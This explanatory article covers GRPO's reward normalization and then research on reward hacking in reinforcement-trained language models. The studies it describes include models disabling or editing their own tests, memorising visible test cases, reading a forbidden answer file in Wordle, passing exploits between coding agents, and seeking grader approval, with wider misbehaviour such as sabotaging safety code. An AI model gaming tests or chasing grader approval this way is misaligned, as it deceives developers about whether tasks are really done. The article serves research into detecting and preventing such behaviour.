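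In the better run, the share of answers that put the final result in a box, as the expected format required, rose from 23% to 69%. The model seems to have learned the format first and some arithmetic later. A designer can avoid this dependence on luck by making successes more common. When the prompt included three worked examples, the model started at 18%, and about 80% of groups of eight answers contained both right and wrong ones.

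### Too much weight or too little

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that correct answers to hard prompts get too little weight, even though the extra weight on these prompts looks like a clear case of overweighting. They compare each answer's advantage, calculated using its group's success rate, with its true advantage, calculated using the model's real success rate p. They count only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because the others produce no update.

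At p = 0.001, the mean reward in those mixed groups is about 6.3% for groups of 16, or 63 times the real success rate. This makes the baseline too high, which lowers the advantages too much. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens on average for every prompt with a success rate below 50%, and in every mixed group when the rate is below 1 in G, where G is the group size. For easy prompts the baseline is too low, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

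Without the division, the error hardly matters for correct answers to hard prompts. A lone correct answer has an advantage of 0.94 instead of the true 0.999. For any prompt with a success rate below 50%, the advantage of a correct answer is on average almost exactly a sixteenth too small, so a slightly larger step size compensates. When groups with no update are included, the average update points exactly along the gradient of p. Yang and colleagues agree that the baseline is unbiased over all groups.

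With the division, the choice of reference decides the answer. The lone correct answer has an advantage of 3.87. This is 3.9 times its true advantage of 0.999, so GRPO overweights it if the aim is to raise the average success rate. But if the reference is the true advantage divided by the true standard deviation, the answer should get

0.999 ÷ √(0.001 × 0.999) = 31.6

and GRPO gives it only an eighth of that. Yang and colleagues use this second reference when they extend their result to GRPO with the division. A rare success therefore gets more weight than its contribution to the average success rate warrants, and less than GRPO would give it in a very large group.

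The figure of 3.9 also overstates the overweighting, because the division roughly doubles the updates from a prompt with a 50% success rate too. Relative to that prompt, one with a 0.1% success rate gets about twice the weight that the average success rate would give it. This multiple would be 16 with very large groups.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction that keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. When a group's success rate is below this estimate, the correction strengthens the updates from its correct answers and weakens those from its wrong ones. The correction does the reverse when the group's rate is above the estimate. This raised GRPO's average score on five maths benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On one of the benchmarks, most of the improvement came from the hardest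 problems.

The gains are evidence that giving hard prompts more weight can help, but they don't show that the baseline error was what limited GRPO's performance. When Yang and colleagues replaced the running estimate with a fixed threshold, the smaller model still scored between 47.8% and 48.1%.

### When the rewards are noisy

Critics of the division also object to how it treats rewards that aren't simply right or wrong. Suppose a second model scores four essays 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The standard deviation is 0.007, so the best essay gets an advantage of 1.41 and the worst −1.41. Scores of 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70 would give the same advantages. A difference of 0.01 may be only grading noise, but GRPO treats it like a large difference in quality.

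Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user requests, with scores from a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on the AlpacaEval benchmark and from 61% to 68% on a set of creative-writing prompts, with another language model judging both. It also raised AlpacaEval scores in two versions that rewarded variety, though the creative-writing score fell by about a point in one of them. It had little effect on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

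*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) also suggests caution about prompts whose rewards barely differ, though it didn't test the division. In its experiments, the gradient from the task grew with the variance of a prompt's rewards. The gradient stayed the same for the terms that keep a model close to its original behaviour and keep its answers varied, so those terms made up most of the update on low-variance prompts. Training only on the prompts with the most variance improved results in planning, maths, web navigation and coding.

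The same filter could discard the rare successes that GRPO emphasises. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group with one success in 16 has less than a quarter of the variance of an evenly split group, so the filter would drop it first. Low variance can mean that the differences are noise, but a single correct answer can also produce it.

Errors by the checker may do less damage. When Hou reversed 10% of the checker's marks at random, training still kept 91% of its usual gain in one run and 106% in the other. Hou argues that random reversals shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by 20%, and that dividing by the standard deviation cancels this exactly. But the reversals also add variance. At a success rate of 18%, they raise the standard deviation from 0.39 to 0.43, so in a large group the average update shrinks by 28% with the division and by 20% without it. Hou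 also points to the Adam optimizer, which largely ignores the overall size of the gradient, and that explanation seems more likely.

### Overconfidence about random outcomes

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a rare outcome count for too little. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a random event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

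Suppose the event has a true probability of 80%, and a group has just two answers, 80% and 90%. When the event happens, the bolder answer earns 0.12 more, because ln(0.9) − ln(0.8) = 0.12. When it doesn't, the bolder answer earns 0.69 less. The average difference is

0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.04

so the honest answer is better. The honest answer loses most of the time, but only by a little, and the rare large penalty for the bolder answer more than makes up for it.

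GRPO removes that difference in size. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always makes the advantages +1 and −1. The bolder answer gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, for an average of +0.6, so training makes it more likely. The same thing happens when the two answers are 90% and 95%, so the predictions drift towards certainty.

In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO ended up predicting 1%, the lowest available probability, for every category with a true rate below 50%, and 99%, the highest, for every category with a true rate above 50%. Bereket and Leskovec found that the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

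They then trained the language model Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. When forced to answer yes or no, the two models were about equally accurate (67% and 68%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Models trained with PPO, which learns a value function for its baseline, were also well calibrated.

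GRPO scales its updates by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group containing a rare success has a small standard deviation, so GRPO overweights that success. In the prediction task, the answers' rewards differ most when the rare outcome occurs, so GRPO underweights that outcome. The division evens out the influence of different groups, which distorts learning whenever the differences in their reward spread carried information.

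### Normalization as a choice of step size

The strongest evidence against the division comes from learned or probabilistic rewards. There is a reasonable argument for it on maths problems with definite answers. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) interpret the division as a way to give each prompt a suitable step size.

The argument concerns *curvature*, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. A large step can overshoot where the curvature is high. Ge and colleagues study a softmax policy whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, with exactly one correct answer per prompt. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1−p). Very hard and very easy prompts therefore have low curvature, so training can safely take larger steps on them. Over a whole step, the bound is instead proportional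 to √(p(1−p)), the number GRPO divides by.

The real curvature can be much lower than this upper limit. In a policy with one logit, the curvature is p(1−p)(1−2p), which is zero when the success rate p is 50%. The division boosts updates least at that point, even though zero curvature is no reason to keep updates small.

Ge and colleagues also prove that GRPO has a better guaranteed learning speed than the same method without the division, as long as the average standard deviation stays below 0.4. The proof assumes that updates for one prompt don't affect any other. This assumption holds only early in training, because in their experiments the gradients for different prompts started out nearly independent but became more entangled over time.

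A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on GSM8K for 500 iterations with three seeds. One version of the training divided the rewards by each group's standard deviation, another divided them by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, and a third only subtracted the mean. The table gives the final accuracy.

| Test problems | Each group's σ | One σ for the batch | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
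| GSM8K, easy | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| GSM8K, hard | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |

Results typically varied by about a point between seeds, so the gaps of two to four points between the first and last columns are probably real. All three versions did equally well for the first 100 iterations. The gap opened over the next 200, as the model's success rates on different prompts spread apart and the division had more differences to act on.

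The advantage disappeared for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems. It ended at 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without. Ge and colleagues point out that in groups of eight, the division can weight one mixed group at most 1.5 times as heavily as another. Adam mostly cancels any scaling that all groups share, so the division has little effect when the unsolved problems have similar success rates.

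They got a slightly better result, 87.1%, by keeping the division and choosing prompts with a high recent standard deviation more often. This uses fewer samples on problems that the model always or never solves. It scored one point higher than the version without the division, with a spread of 0.6 points between seeds, so this is weak evidence that it works better.

Hou's comparison of GRPO variants, which used the prompt with worked examples, found even smaller differences. After 80 steps, standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, but this lead was no larger than the differences between runs of the same variant. The four variants Hou tested averaged between 49.7% and 53.7%.

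Dr. GRPO's small lead is the opposite of what Ge and colleagues found, but two runs per variant are too few to establish the lead, and Dr. GRPO also treats answer length differently. Hou's comparison may also have been too short to show the effect of the division, which wasn't visible in Ge and colleagues' experiments until about iteration 100. Each of those iterations used twice as many prompts as one of Hou's steps.

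## When a coding model starts to exploit its tests

GRPO gives a rare success extra weight whether the answer is correct or merely gets past the checker. This matters most for programming tasks, where an automatic test determines the reward and a program can sometimes pass without doing what the task's designers intended. Getting a high reward this way is called *reward hacking*.

Reinforcement learning seems to make models more likely to exploit their tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks and linked R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to a substantially higher rate of exploits. A model may also exploit a loophole in very few of its answers for much of its training, then suddenly start exploiting it in most of them.

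### 325 training runs with a known loophole

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when this change would happen. They used GRPO to train two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B (0.6 and 4 billion weights), on programming problems from LeetCode. Every run had a loophole that the experimenters knew about. In 305 of the 325 runs, the model could pass by interfering with the check on its own code. In the other 20, it could pass by fitting its code to the few examples in the problem statement.

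An answer earned half a point for compiling and three more for passing either the full tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposed. The reward was therefore the same for solving a problem and for exploiting the loophole. The experimenters tracked the difference by labelling every answer as correct, exploiting or other. In the main environment, an answer that tampered with the check counted as exploiting even if its code also solved the problem.

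They define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. A run can therefore contain a good deal of hacking before its onset. If a run never reaches the threshold, its last step counts as the onset.

The runs covered 33 training recipes and produced more than 19 million answers. A *recipe* consists of the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

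### Why the starting rate did not settle the onset

Deng and colleagues found that a model that exploited the loophole fairly often at the start could take much longer to reach the onset than one that rarely did.

One reason may be the way GRPO calculates advantages. The examples here leave out the half point for compiling. If four answers in a group of 16 exploit the loophole and the other 12 are correct, all 16 get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. If one answer exploits the loophole and the other 15 fail, the exploit has an advantage of 3.87. The model that exploits the loophole less often is therefore trained more strongly to exploit it, because it has no correct answers that earn the same reward.

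This may also explain why exploitation began earlier in these experiments when the problems went from easy to hard, as they often do in training, than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with exploits.

The overall rate also does not show which exploits will spread. In the environment with visible examples, many answers passed the examples with a genuine but faulty program. Answers that memorised the examples were much rarer at first but eventually dominated.

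Even when the recipe was identical, repeated runs had different onsets. Chance plays a large part when an exploit is rare, because the model has to wait for the first one, as it does for a rare correct answer. Suppose the probability of an exploit is 0.01% per answer, and each step uses 256 answers, the usual number in these experiments. The chance that a step contains at least one exploit is

1 − 0.9999²⁵⁶ = 2.5%

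so the first one takes about 40 steps on average. But one run in ten would find it within about four steps, and one in ten would still not have found it after 90. Two runs with the same recipe could be far apart before either had learned anything about the loophole.

Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more answers per problem can make the onset earlier. With 64 answers per problem instead of 16, each step has 1,024 answers, and the average wait in this example falls from 40 steps to 10. The model has to produce about 10,000 answers either way, so part of the speedup comes from counting time in steps.

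### Forecasting a sharp change with a nearly linear rule

SimHack is a simulator that replaces the language model with a table. For each programming problem, the table holds the probabilities that an answer will be correct, exploit the loophole or do neither. Each simulated step has three parts:

1. The simulator picks the problems that come next in the recipe and randomly draws a group of answers for each, using the probabilities in the table.
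2. It gives each answer an advantage, calculated from its group's rewards as in GRPO.
3. It uses these advantages to update the scores for all the problems, including those that weren't in the batch, and turns the scores into new probabilities.

Every problem has one score for correct answers and one for exploits, and the score for other answers stays at 0. Each score is the starting logit z plus an offset Δ, which begins at 0 and represents everything that training has changed. Apart from some smoothing over recent steps, the update is

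Δ ← (1 + ηA)·Δ + ηb

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the answers in the batch. A rule of this form, which multiplies by one number and adds another, is called *affine*. The softmax function then gives the probability of an exploit:

P(exploit) = exp(z + Δ for exploits) ÷ [1 + exp(z + Δ for correct answers) + exp(z + Δ for exploits)]

To calculate A and b, the simulator gives each problem two short lists of numbers. One describes how strongly its answers affect other problems, and the other describes how strongly other problems affect it. The inner product of one problem's outgoing list and another's incoming list gives the first problem's effect on the second. This resembles the formula for interference between states, but the simulator learns its lists from complete training runs instead of calculating gradients.

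A simplified example shows how an affine rule can produce a sharp change. Suppose an answer either exploits the loophole or doesn't, and the probability of the exploit starts at 0.1%. Each step multiplies the exploit's offset by 1.05 and adds 0.02.

| Step | Offset of the exploit's score | Share of answers that exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1.3 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 4.2 | 6% |
| 60 | 7.1 | 54% |
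| 70 | 11.8 | 99% |

The share takes 52 steps to reach 10% and only 13 more to reach 90%. Someone who drew a straight line through the shares at steps 0 and 30 would predict an onset after more than 5,000 steps. Using a straight line through the offsets instead, they would predict about 156 steps, which is closer, but only the update rule gives the correct answer of 60.

In the full simulator, A and b change with every batch. As exploits become more common, the simulator draws more of them, and these draws change the scores again. Each update is affine for a given batch, but the simulation as a whole is not linear. Because the draws are random, repeated simulations of one recipe give different onsets, as repeated training runs do.

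### How good the forecasts were

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes with different problem orders, learning rates and numbers of answers per problem. The simulator used no data from the larger model's training runs, but it needed that model's starting probabilities, which the researchers estimated from 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems.

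The researchers ran each of the eight recipes ten times. For comparison, they used five of each recipe's runs to predict the other five, and repeated this with 100 different splits.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The rank correlation would be 1 if the forecasts ordered all eight recipes correctly. Real runs can do worse than a simulator because the median of five runs is noisy, while SimHack's median comes from 100 simulated runs. More real runs would probably have narrowed the gap.

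For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because no real or simulated run reached the onset, so each run's last step was recorded as its onset. The forecast was correct, but predicting that no onset will occur is easier than predicting the step at which one occurs. Without this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9% and the other method's is 26.9%, so SimHack is still more accurate.

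The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset. On this measure, SimHack did better than the real runs for four recipes and worse for three. A cautious designer would care more about the 20th percentile than the median, since a single run might be one of the early ones.

The forecasts are cheap once the simulator exists. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Five real runs of all eight recipes would take nearly 2,000. (SimHack's total leaves out the million or so answers that give the larger model's starting probabilities.)

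### Choosing a safer order of problems

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose a *curriculum*, the order in which a model meets its training problems. They wrote curricula by hand, intended to delay hacking, and picked the four that did best in simulation. In real training runs, the onset of hacking, when half the model's answers exploited the loophole, came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary curricula. The share of correct answers before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

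This result doesn't show how much the simulator contributed, because the four chosen curricula differed in design from the ordinary ones and the experiment had no group of handwritten curricula that the simulator had rejected. Across all eight curricula, though, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the simulator could probably distinguish better designs from worse ones.

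The method is more limited than these results make it look. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a simulator fitted to one set of problems can forecast only recipes that use the same set. The method also needs a label for every answer in the reference runs, so someone must already know the loophole and be able to detect its use. It can't predict an exploit that a larger model will discover but the smaller one never tried. Delaying the onset of hacking leaves the loophole open, so the delay is useful mainly to designers who can stop or repair the training when hacking appears.

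### What carries over to other tasks

A model that has learned to exploit one test might do so only on that task, or it might exploit tests on other tasks too. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game. The model has to combine several numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can also edit the files that contain the problem and the test, so it can pass without solving anything. The experimenters could check every expression exactly, and they never used the result in training.

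Researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to exploit the test. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 example answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. All of these answers passed the test, but about 1.2%, fewer than 200, did so by exploiting it. Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, still had an exploit rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but it rose to between 80% and 90% during training.

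The exploit rate stayed near zero for Llama 3.1-8B and below 20% for two smaller models. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploiting examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its rate also stayed near zero throughout. A few of these examples had been enough to change the result of reinforcement learning, although the model's behaviour beforehand looked almost the same with or without them.

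A model's starting tendency to hack still matters if everything else is equal. In a further experiment on three small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that exploited the test. The models began hacking sooner with shares of 10% and 20% than with 5%.

To see whether the behaviour transferred, the experimenters gave the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and showed them only some of the tests. Another language model judged whether each answer that passed the visible tests had exploited them. This table shows the share that had:

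| Model | Original model | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

Qwen3-8B's exploitation rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, so almost all of the increase came from the second stage. In the arithmetic game, the models mostly learned to disable the test, but on HumanEval they instead wrote code that reproduced the visible answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit tests rather than one trick. The judging model's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that exploitation increased.

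In a 2025 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a much broader change. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes how models learned to exploit the tests in Anthropic's own coding environments and then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Khalifa and colleagues also discuss the experiment and mention sabotage of safety-related code and cooperation with malicious users.

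Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated two versions of the experiment with four openly available models. When the prompt described several exploits and told the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. Only two did in the other version, where the models learned about the exploits beforehand from about 70,000 artificial documents.

The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. With the documents, the models that learned to hack had average misalignment scores ranging from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where one model misbehaved 65% of the time. That model's increase is also less certain than it looks, because a control model trained with the exploits disabled drifted slightly in the same direction.

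The documents may have caused part of the effect. Two of the four models scored significantly higher on misalignment after reading them, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this increase in their own experiment. Learning to exploit a test can accompany wider misbehaviour, but the extent seems to depend on the model and its earlier training.

### Repetition without training

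Hacking can also become frequent within one long session, with no change to the model's weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games kept in their context, the text a model can see while it works. The answer to each game was in a file that the models could find but were not supposed to use. Three of the five models tested this way sometimes read the file, usually after playing several games without it. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again.

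The information in the model's context is enough to explain this behaviour, which Roth and colleagues call addictive. After the first exploit, the context contains the location of the file and a record of how well the exploit worked. No weight update has strengthened the behaviour, so a new session without that record would start at the original rate of exploitation. In the training experiments, the change is in the weights and remains when the context is empty.

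Selection may explain part of the pattern. Suppose that in half of its sessions a model exploits the file in 90% of games, and in the rest it never does. Its overall rate is 45%, but after one exploit the chance of another is 90%, even if the first had no influence on the second. An experimenter could separate selection from influence by inserting an exploit into some sessions at random.

Exploits can also pass between models through example programs. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce a coding agent that exploited its tests. They then showed its passing programs to other agents as references for new tasks. Given ten of these programs, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited the tests in 85% of its answers. GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%, so a capable model doesn't necessarily copy the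 exploits it sees.

In a further test, each agent received the previous agent's passing programs as references. Genuine solutions usually diluted the exploits over several steps. On hard tasks, where genuine solutions were scarce, the exploits sometimes persisted or became more common after the original agent was no longer involved. The scarcity of correct answers favours exploits here too, although the later agents had no new training.

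### Does reward reinforce only what an agent has tried?

All the trained models in these experiments had to produce an exploit, or see one in their examples, before reinforcement learning could amplify it. In a policy-gradient method, reward changes the weights that produced the agent's actual behaviour, so an action the agent never takes isn't directly reinforced, however high its reward would have been. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, concludes from this that researchers shouldn't assume a trained agent will have reward as its goal. An agent rewarded for putting away rubbish may learn to care about rubbish, or may simply learn habits that lead to clean rooms.

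He compares this to addictive drugs. A drug might be extremely rewarding, but a person who has never tried it feels no pull towards it from past rewards. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will learn the behaviour that earns the most reward, but they assume that it explores every option thoroughly. Real-world agents don't, and a sensible agent might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

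The SimHack experiments fit the first part of this argument. If exploits are rare, the model has to find one by chance, and it will do so sooner with more samples. *Countdown-Code* fits it too, because removing fewer than 200 examples kept one model from hacking at all.

Several alignment researchers have replied that limited exploration gives less protection than Turner suggests. An agent can come to pursue reward without having tried every way of getting it. Whenever the behaviour that earns the most reward in training differs from completing the task, a policy that predicts what the grader will reward will earn more than one that simply does the task, so training should favour it. Limited exploration would prevent this only if such cases almost never arose. Others object that Turner's argument is too broad, because an agent that plans with a learned model of its rewards could choose an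 action it has never taken. Turner has since limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with such a model. Some critics accept the point about reinforcement but say that earlier alignment work had already made it.

Rewarding one action also makes similar actions more likely elsewhere, so it is hard to say exactly what counts as a model having tried something. In *Countdown-Code*, models rewarded for disabling one kind of test later exploited another kind in a different way, although reinforcement learning had never rewarded them for that behaviour.

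The experiments so far don't show whether a model hacks out of habit or to satisfy its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for attempts to satisfy the grader. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that always skips difficult tests out of habit is hacking without being reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model may also behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

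They trained two copies of a model on artificial documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the alternative. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap.

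Højmark and colleagues measured several checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat. In a separate test, the model had to choose between breaking a promise and failing a task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards raised its gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points.

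These results count against the view that a trained model is unlikely to pursue reward. They don't contradict Turner's account of how reward acts on the weights, because sensitivity to the grader can be a behaviour that earned reward in training. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants it for some other purpose. The trend over training comes from one run, and most of the measurements behind it concern coding style.

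### Rejecting an experience before learning from it

If an exploit must occur before reward can reinforce it, an agent could in principle refuse to learn from the exploit. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built agents that do this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Unlike SimHack, which forecasts an entire training run, their method forecasts the effect of a single experience.

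The agent keeps a memory of past experiences, a value function, and a reward model that predicts the reward for each action. If a new reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience as usual. If the reward is surprising, the agent makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains for a while on the existing memory, and the other trains for equally long on the same memory plus the new experience. The agent then tests both copies in simulation and scores each with

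score = predicted rewards over n steps + γⁿ × predicted value after the last step

using its current reward model and value function. It stores the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other one. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

One of the test tasks involves moving a box upwards, and a faulty cell gives an extra reward of 5. Suppose the reward model has learned that moving the box up earns 1 and moving it down loses 1, but it predicts 0 for the faulty cell. The copy without the new experience moves the box up ten times and scores 10. The copy with the new experience alternates between the faulty cell and moving the box down, so its actual reward over ten steps is 25 − 5 = 20. But the current reward model gives it a score of only −5, so the agent rejects the experience. (The example leaves out the value after the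 last step.) Rejecting the experience also keeps the reward model from learning that the faulty cell gives extra reward.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that this rule rejects any experience that would lower the copy's true performance by more than 2ε, provided every score is within ε of true performance. The factor is 2 because both scores can be wrong, in opposite directions. If scores can be off by 3 points, an experience that lowers true performance by 5 points might still be accepted. In practice, the scores are not guaranteed to be within ε.

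The method was tested on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, each with a flawed reward. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the flaws. Agents with the check performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained directly on the correct reward.

Further tests help to explain why the method works:

- An agent that discarded every surprising reward avoided the exploit but never learned the best behaviour, because some surprises were legitimate.
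- Comparing the agent before and after one gradient step did not reliably prevent hacking. A single step barely changes the policy, and by the time it does, the value function and the reward model already favour the exploit.
- An agent without the check, but with a reward model that stopped learning after the initial training, matched the best possible results in five of the seven tasks. In those tasks, good initial data may matter more than the forecasts. The agent did badly where its reward model contained errors.

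The check made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the simulated robots. It also depends on initial data that contain no exploits. In the box task, agents with no such data hacked just as ordinary agents did, but 300 steps of initial training prevented this. For the robots, data from random movements were enough, because such movements were unlikely to trigger the flaws. The method also fails if the initial reward model already rewards the wrong thing. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game where an agent collects bonuses instead of finishing the race. If the reward model has learned to reward collecting bonuses, the check allows it.

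The method was not tested on language models. It would be harder to use there because a rare correct program and a rare exploit can earn the same surprising reward. The check would help only if the learned reward model could already tell a program that works from one that only passes the tests.
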